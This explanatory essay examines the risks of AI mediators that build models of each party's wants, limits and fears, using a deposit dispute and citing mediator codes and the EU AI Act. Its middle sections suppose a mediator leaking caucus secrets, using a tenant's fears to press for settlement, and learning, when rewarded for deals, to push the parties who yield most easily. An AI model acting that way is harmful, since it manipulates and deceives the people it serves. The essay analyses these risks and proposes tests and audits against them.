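One precaution is to score a draft's clarity separately from how much support it has. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, does this by rating how specific a statement is, how well justified it is, and whether it acknowledges other perspectives. Claude's ratings closely matched those of two human coders. A specificity rating would probably flag "the reasonable cost of repairs" as vague, but it might miss a clause that looks precise even though the parties read it differently.

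A more direct check is to ask each party in private how the clause would apply to a particular case, such as how much the landlord could deduct for the stain on the bathroom ceiling. If the tenant says $50 and the landlord says $400, they don't yet agree on what the clause allows. A landlord who wants to keep the clause vague might give a low figure to get it accepted, but would then find it awkward to object if the mediator proposed writing that figure into the agreement.

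Some disagreements aren't worth resolving, and a draft can state them openly instead. The essay by Tessler and colleagues allows for statements that set out what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees. In the dispute over the flat, the draft could record that the parties disagree about who caused the damp but will each pay half of what an independent surveyor says the repairs should cost. The tenant and the landlord might like that clause less than the vague one, but they would at least be voting for the same terms.

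## What can go wrong when a mediator models each party's mind?

A mediator privately asks the tenant and the landlord how much the landlord may keep, to check whether they read the repairs clause the same way. The tenant expects to lose $200, the landlord expects to keep $1,000, and only the mediator knows both answers. It could use that knowledge to fix the clause, or to collect both signatures before either party notices the mismatch.

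A party model can hold at least five kinds of information, and a mediator can use or misuse each of them:

| What the model holds | Example | Good use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | The tenant needs somewhere for two children to sleep in June | Finding a trade | Putting the mediator's theory in place of the tenant's words |
| Reservation value | The tenant would go to court rather than accept less than 40 points | Dropping hopeless proposals | Offering 41 |
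| Beliefs about the facts | The tenant thinks a court case would take a year | Correcting mistakes | Leaving a convenient mistake alone |
| Beliefs about the other side | The tenant thinks the landlord ignored the letters about damp on purpose | Clearing up misunderstandings | Feeding the tenant's suspicion |
| Emotional triggers | The tenant panics when a deadline is close | Slowing down | Setting a deadline |

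Human mediators also form a mental model of a tenant, but they forget much of it after the case. Software can store its model exactly for years and compare it with its models of thousands of other tenants.

### Why a mediator needs one anyway

A mediator that formed no view of the parties would avoid these dangers, but it would be of little use. It couldn't find the trade between the date and the deposit, and it would miss misunderstandings. Suppose the landlord never saw the three letters about damp because they went to a managing agent who had left. The mediator would have to know what each side believes to see that this part of the quarrel comes from a mistake.

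Mediators' professional duties also call for some understanding of each party. The best-known American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised in 2005. It lists identifying interests as one purpose of mediation. Under the code, if a party seems to have trouble understanding the process or the options, the mediator should look into it and consider adjustments. A mediator who becomes aware of domestic abuse must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation.

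Suppose a tenant argues for an hour about where the children will sleep, then gives up June without a word after a short break. A mediator with a good model of what the tenant wants would ask the tenant in private what happened during the break, while a mediator without one would just see an agreement.

### Explaining away what a party says

A mediator that has learned to look for the interests behind stated positions can start to treat everything a party says as cover for something else. Suppose it is 80% sure that the tenant's insistence on June is really about money, and the tenant says, "It isn't about the money." The mediator expects a tenant who doesn't care about money to say this 90% of the time. If it expects a tenant who does care to say it only 20% of the time, Bayes' rule cuts its confidence from 80% to 47%. But if it expects such a tenant to say it 80% of the time, its confidence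 falls only to 78%, even though the tenant has directly contradicted its theory.

The 80% may not deserve much trust. In the reading test by Li and colleagues, an LLM was almost as confident when it was wrong about a party's top priority as when it was right. A mediator that acts on a confident but wrong reading might offer the tenant $600 to leave in the middle of June, then mistake the refusal for haggling.

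A mediator can guard against misreading a party by showing them its reading and letting them correct it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes something similar in a dispute over three highway contracts. The dispute had been stuck for more than a year, with the contractor claiming over $34 million and a record of more than 60,000 pages. The mediator used AI to find the most valuable disputed items and the places where the two sides were closer than they sounded, then wrote up to ten questions for each side. Each side could amend the questions before the other saw them. After both sides answered in writing, they settled for $20 million in two days.

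One successful case can't show how much the AI contributed. Companies with lawyers are good at correcting questions about the cost of a delay, but it is harder to correct someone's theory about your motives. The American Arbitration Association tells mediators to check what an LLM writes against "external ground truth". An invoice can show what a delay cost, but nothing in the file will explain why the tenant wants June. The UK Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) likewise tells mediators to check AI output by hand. A mediator who checks it without asking the tenant is only comparing the AI's guess with their own.

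A stricter rule might help. The mediator could use its interpretation of what a party wants to choose questions, but not to choose proposals until the party has accepted that interpretation. But a tenant who is afraid of the landlord may confirm whatever keeps the peace, so the rule needs an exception for when the mediator suspects coercion. That exception gives the mediator back some of the power that the rule was meant to remove.

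### What a proposal gives away

Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on what a party says in caucus, "directly or indirectly", without that party's consent.

An AI mediator might repeat one side's secret to the other. Before training, the small model that Hua and colleagues studied often gave away its own limit, and a mediator has to keep two parties' limits secret. Larger models are probably more discreet, but providers should test this. A secret can also get out without the mediator making a mistake. Kim warns that legal and business teams looking for an edge may put confidential settlement proposals into a commercial AI platform. The platform's operator may keep them, and the client may accidentally give up attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court.

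Indirect leaks, in which the mediator reveals a party's limit without stating it, are harder to prevent. Suppose a seller tells the mediator in caucus that they will accept no less than 60, and the buyer says in another caucus that they will pay no more than 100. The mediator proposes 80. If the buyer knows that this mediator always proposes the midpoint of the two limits, the buyer can double 80 and subtract 100 to get the seller's limit of 60. The buyer can then reject 80 and offer 61.

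A mediator could blur its proposals by adding 10, subtracting 10 or leaving the price alone, with equal probability. A buyer who sees 80 would then know only that the halfway point was 70, 80 or 90, and so that the seller's limit is 40, 60 or 80. If the limit is 60, the mediator would propose 70, 80 or 90, and both sides could still accept any of these, although one could lose half its gain by chance. Blurring would do more damage if the two sides' limits were closer together. If the seller's limit were 90, the mediator would propose 85, 95 or 105. The seller would reject 85, and the buyer would reject 105.

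Some human mediators protect the parties' answers instead. *Mediation after ABA Opinion 518* (Kichaven, 2025) describes the usual "mediator's proposal", a last resort when talks stall. Each side privately answers yes or no to the same terms. If either says no, the mediator announces that there is no deal, and the side that refused never learns how the other answered. A buyer who refuses 80 therefore doesn't learn whether the seller would have taken it, but may still infer something from the figure itself.

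Engineers can reduce direct leaks by keeping what the tenant said in caucus from the component that writes to the landlord. But some component needs both sides' secrets to find a trade, and its proposal will reflect them. The mediator could therefore ask a seller to consent to the particular proposal: "I'd like to suggest 80. The buyer may be able to guess your limit from it." That follows the code, but it relies on the mediator working out what the buyer could infer.

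An experiment could measure leaks of both kinds. Researchers would plant a secret in one party's caucus and afterwards ask the other party to guess it. If people guess better when the mediator knew the secret than when the mediator didn't, the secret has leaked, even if no message mentions it.

Hale and Gratch's study shows why reading the transcripts isn't enough to tell how a mediator learned what a party wants. In one published message, their AI mediator told both sides that the seller wanted an apology and no refund. It had followed the conversation, but it could also see in the seller's file how many points the seller had put on an apology. Running the same conversation again with different points in the file would show which source it used.

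### Pressure without a lie

An AI mediator that knows what frightens a party can get that party to agree without saying anything false. If a tenant dreads uncertainty and gives in when a deadline is close, the mediator could send its proposal on Friday evening, leave it open until noon on Saturday and mention that court cases can take a year. Each of these steps might look ordinary in a transcript.

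If a developer rewards an AI system for settlements, the system may learn without instructions to press the people who yield most easily, because that is the easiest way to a deal. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, accommodating parties accepted nearly every settlement. Human mediators are tempted to do the same. Kichaven, who mediates commercial cases, thinks a mediator may choose a settlement figure because one side seems more malleable or more eager to leave.

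Experiments on AI mediation offer only indirect evidence of how much could go wrong. In Hale and Gratch's study, the AI mediator calmed sellers, which is usually welcome. But an angry seller who is right to refuse an offer may accept it once calm, and measuring emotion wouldn't show whether the refusal was right. People's trust doesn't protect them either, since the interviewer that affirmed students too much gained about as much trust as the professionals did.

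The American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), an ethics opinion also known as Formal Opinion 518, already holds lawyers who mediate to a higher standard of honesty than lawyers who negotiate for a client. A client's lawyer may play down the client's willingness to compromise because everyone expects that, but parties who have been told that the mediator is neutral have no such reason to be on their guard. A lawyer-mediator therefore may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" while knowing it is false.

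The mediator also shouldn't tell a party that a settlement is in their best interest, or imply it by warning that the court will probably rule against them. But the mediator can give an opinion on how the court is likely to rule, and can share true information that makes the right choice obvious.

The last permission is sensible, but a detailed model of a party makes it easier to abuse. The mediator can tell the anxious tenant about year-long court cases and leave out how often tenants recover their deposits. The American Bar Association also forbids misleading statements, which might cover such omissions. But the tenant sees only what the mediator sends them, so they can't tell what is missing.

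Predictions of what a court would do can add to the pressure, because a party can't easily argue with a percentage. In its *CJC AI Consultation Response* (2026), the Civil Mediation Council wants anyone who cites an AI prediction in a mediation in England and Wales to declare that AI produced it, and potentially which tool, so that the mediator and the other party can question it properly.

A provider could go further by giving both sides the same factual information, requiring a day or two between the proposal and the signature, and letting the mediator use information about emotional triggers only to slow the negotiation down. It could also test for exploitation by running the same cases with and without the emotional entries in the party model. If parties accept worse terms when the model includes their fears, the mediator is using those fears against them. The test is easy to run with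 simulated parties, but they have only the fears that someone wrote for them. Testing with real people is slow and means knowingly exposing some of them to the version that might exploit them.

### Who gets the 40 points

With a seller's minimum of 60 and a buyer's maximum of 100, any price in between is better for both than no deal. A deal creates 40 points of value, and the price determines who gets them:

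| Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1 | 39 |
| 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 99 | 39 | 1 |

A mediator that knows both limits can propose any of these prices and expect both parties to accept, unless one holds out for a better deal. The joint value is the same at every price, so a mediator that always proposed 61 would get the top score in a study that measured only agreements and joint value. The seller would have no reason to complain, because the seller doesn't know that the buyer would have paid 100.

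The mediator can work out the limits without asking for them. If a limit lies between 0 and 100, seven honest yes-or-no answers about particular prices are enough to find it to within one point.

A mediator has more possible deals to choose from when a dispute involves more issues. In the dispute over the flat, it could give the tenant the date and 44% of the deposit, which is worth 83 points to the tenant and 45 to the landlord. Or it could give the landlord the whole deposit and three-sevenths of the date, which is worth 40 to the tenant and 89 to the landlord. Both sides would prefer either deal to going to court, and both deals are efficient, so a program that searches for good trades would list both, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

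Kichaven argues that the only proposal that could be neutral even in theory is the midpoint between the last offer and the last demand, and that this fails in practice because parties stop conceding once they expect it. If the buyer stops at 70 and the seller at 110, the midpoint is 90. If the seller had held out at 130, it would be 100. The midpoint isn't very neutral, then, because it rewards whoever started with the more extreme demand and moved the least.

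Kichaven's remedy is for the lawyers on both sides to help shape the proposal, which the mediator issues only if each lawyer would recommend it to their client. If the parties have stopped at 55 and 65, the mediator might suggest 60 and adjust it after talking to both lawyers. Kichaven expects such proposals to succeed almost every time. That is unsurprising, because both lawyers have already approved the figure. The method stops the mediator from choosing alone, but it depends on each side having a competent lawyer, and the tenant may not have one.

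An AI mediator could follow a published rule, such as dividing the gains equally. Anyone could then check whether it had kept to the rule, which is usually not possible with a human mediator. But with an exact rule like this, each side could use the price and its own limit (the worst price it would accept) to work out the other's limit. The rule would also give each side a reason to misstate its limit. The mediator could instead tell the parties only that their limits overlap and let them settle the price themselves. That reveals much less, but they might haggle until the deal collapses.

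Unfair divisions would be easier to see across many cases than in one. In the example, the seller's share of the gains is the price minus 60, divided by 40. A provider could calculate this share for every settlement and see whether landlords, companies or fluent English speakers tend to get more. It could also rerun a case after swapping the parties' names or writing styles. Hale and Gratch warn that LLMs pick up human biases from their training text, which would keep a mediator from being neutral, and that they may take an overly Western view of disputes between cultures. The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the recorded limits. If companies routinely overstate theirs, the mediator will seem to treat them worse than it does.

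### Who keeps the model

The mediator's operator may have interests of its own. Suppose a letting agency sends 200 disputes a year to the same AI service, while each tenant uses it once. The operator earns more if the agency comes back, and the agency is more likely to come back if deposit disputes cost landlords little. If the operator keeps whichever version of the mediator leads to the most renewals, it may end up with one that favors landlords, even if nobody told the system to.

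The company would also learn what tenants in general will accept. Removing names from its records would protect past tenants' identities, but the company could still tell the agency that families with children usually settle for half of the deposit, which could weaken the next family's bargaining position.

The Model Standards deal with simpler versions of this problem. A mediator must disclose any relationship with a party that could reasonably raise doubts about impartiality, and may then continue if everyone agrees. If the conflict of interest might undermine the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw even if the parties want to continue. The mediator also shouldn't agree to a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement.

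The human mediators in the experiment by Hale and Gratch earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed, depending on how much of the possible joint value the deal achieved, and no bonus if a party walked away. That is a reasonable way to motivate participants in a study, but it would give a real mediator a reason to discourage a party from leaving. A flat fee, such as the one Adri charges, avoids this, but a company that wants to advertise its settlement rate still has an interest in getting parties to settle.

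A party with better advice can benefit, without any help from the operator, by controlling what the mediator learns about it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60. If the buyer's advisers tell the buyer to claim a maximum of 80, a mediator that splits the difference will propose 70 instead of 80, and the buyer will gain 30 points while the seller gains 10. The honest seller loses out because the mediator models the seller's limit accurately but not the buyer's. Many sellers wouldn't notice, just as people in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice that a weaker agent had got them worse terms.

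According to the American Arbitration Association, the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution's equality standard includes guarding against the imbalance that arises when one party has more advanced tools. A service could offer both sides the same AI adviser, though a company could still bring a better one of its own.

Deleting the model of each party when the case ends would limit what the operator can learn, and a separate body could compare the results of repeat customers with those of one-time users. But settlement terms are usually confidential, and deleting the models destroys evidence an auditor needs. A compromise would be to run the live system on invented disputes in which each side's limits are known. An auditor could then see who gained without reading anyone's secrets.

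### The rules for mediators

The Model Standards, which date from 2005, rest on self-determination, defined as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". A mediator may not undermine it to raise the settlement rate or because of pressure from the organization that provides the mediation. This rule could also apply to an AI mediator under commercial pressure. Mediators must also avoid favoritism, bias and prejudice, and keep everything they learn in the mediation confidential.

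These duties aren't law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they were written for human mediators. The American Arbitration Association reported in June 2026 that the three organizations were reviewing them, partly to address the use of AI. Formal Opinion 518 applies only to lawyers who mediate. Kichaven adds that the opinion has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that mediation's confidentiality may keep a mediator's misconduct out of a disciplinary hearing. Kichaven wants the parties' lawyers to insist on the rules, which again does little for people without lawyers.

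Recent guidance on AI mostly concerns the choice of tools. The Family Mediation Council tells mediators to get clients' consent, to find out whether a tool's maker trains its systems on users' data, and to ask whether a tool could make them seem partial. Virginia courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* recommends disclosing any technology and letting parties opt out of mediation if they are uncomfortable with it. (For someone who can't afford a trial, leaving the mediation altogether may not be much of an option.)

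The American Arbitration Association says mediators should disclose at the start which tools they will use, what data the tools will process, and whether the AI will help with administration, substance or both. According to Mondaq's *Civil Mediation Council consults on draft code of professional practice for mediators*, the council's draft code would allow digital tools only where their purpose and scope are clear, safeguards are in place and the participants consent, though it doesn't mention AI by name. UMass Amherst (2026) reports that its dispute resolution center and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution have also released guidance on AI for mediators, judges and other third parties. The guidance expands on standards that the two bodies issued in 2022 and the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025.

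### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes out of court). Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, limits the second group to proceedings whose outcomes "produce legal effects for the parties".

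The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft treats both arbitration and mediation as alternative dispute resolution but distinguishes them by whether their outcomes are binding. An arbitrator's award binds the parties, so AI that helps an arbitrator reason about the case will usually be high-risk. AI that helps a mediator typically won't be, because the outcome of mediation isn't binding by itself.

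That makes sense when mediation fails, but a settlement usually becomes a binding contract once the parties sign it, and some courts turn settlements into orders. The draft leaves legal effects to each country's law, so the same AI mediator could fall into different categories in different countries. A service that mediates a case and then decides it would also be harder to exempt, because its decision would bind the parties. It would decide the case knowing what each side had admitted in caucus.

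Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system in the high-risk category can avoid the heavier duties if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. One of the draft's examples treats a system as profiling because it processes personal data automatically to evaluate and predict people's behavior, which is also what a model of a party's mind does. An arbitration service that added such a model to an exempt tool would therefore lose the exemption. Strangely, a mediation service could build a much more intimate model and typically wouldn't need an exemption, because it wouldn't be in the high-risk category.

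The European Commission also excludes tools that parties and their lawyers use for themselves from this high-risk category, so the category doesn't address the advantage one side gets from a better adviser. Arbitration bodies, including the SCC Arbitration Institute, sent a joint response to the consultation. Wolters Kluwer published the objection that the draft could place duties on institutions that only administer cases, even though the arbitrators make the decisions. This objection is weaker for AI mediation, where the company running the service may also control the mediator's memory and goals.

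Even where the high-risk duties apply, they do not take effect for this category until 2 December 2027. Amendments to the Act postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duty to help people recognize when they are dealing with AI took effect earlier, on 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, but losing part of a deposit may not count as significant.

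Taken together, the rules cover some of the dangers much better than others:

| Danger | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A reading overrides the party's words | Free and informed choices, and human checks on AI output | Whether a party may see and correct its own model |
| A caucus secret leaks | No direct or indirect disclosure without consent | How to tell what a proposal reveals |
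| The mediator presses a party to settle | No coercion, and no false or misleading statements by lawyer-mediators | Choosing true facts and deadlines to suit a party's fears |
| The mediator decides who gains | Impartiality | How to measure the division of the gains, and who checks it |
| The operator or a better-advised party benefits | Disclosure of conflicts, and no fees that depend on the result | What a company may learn across cases, and how to correct for unequal advice |

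Nearly all of the guidance mentions consent, but people can consent only to what they have been told about. A tenant who is told "Your mediator uses AI" learns very little. If the tenant were told "This system will estimate the lowest offer you would accept, use the estimate to write proposals and keep it for two years", they would at least know to ask who else can see the estimate.
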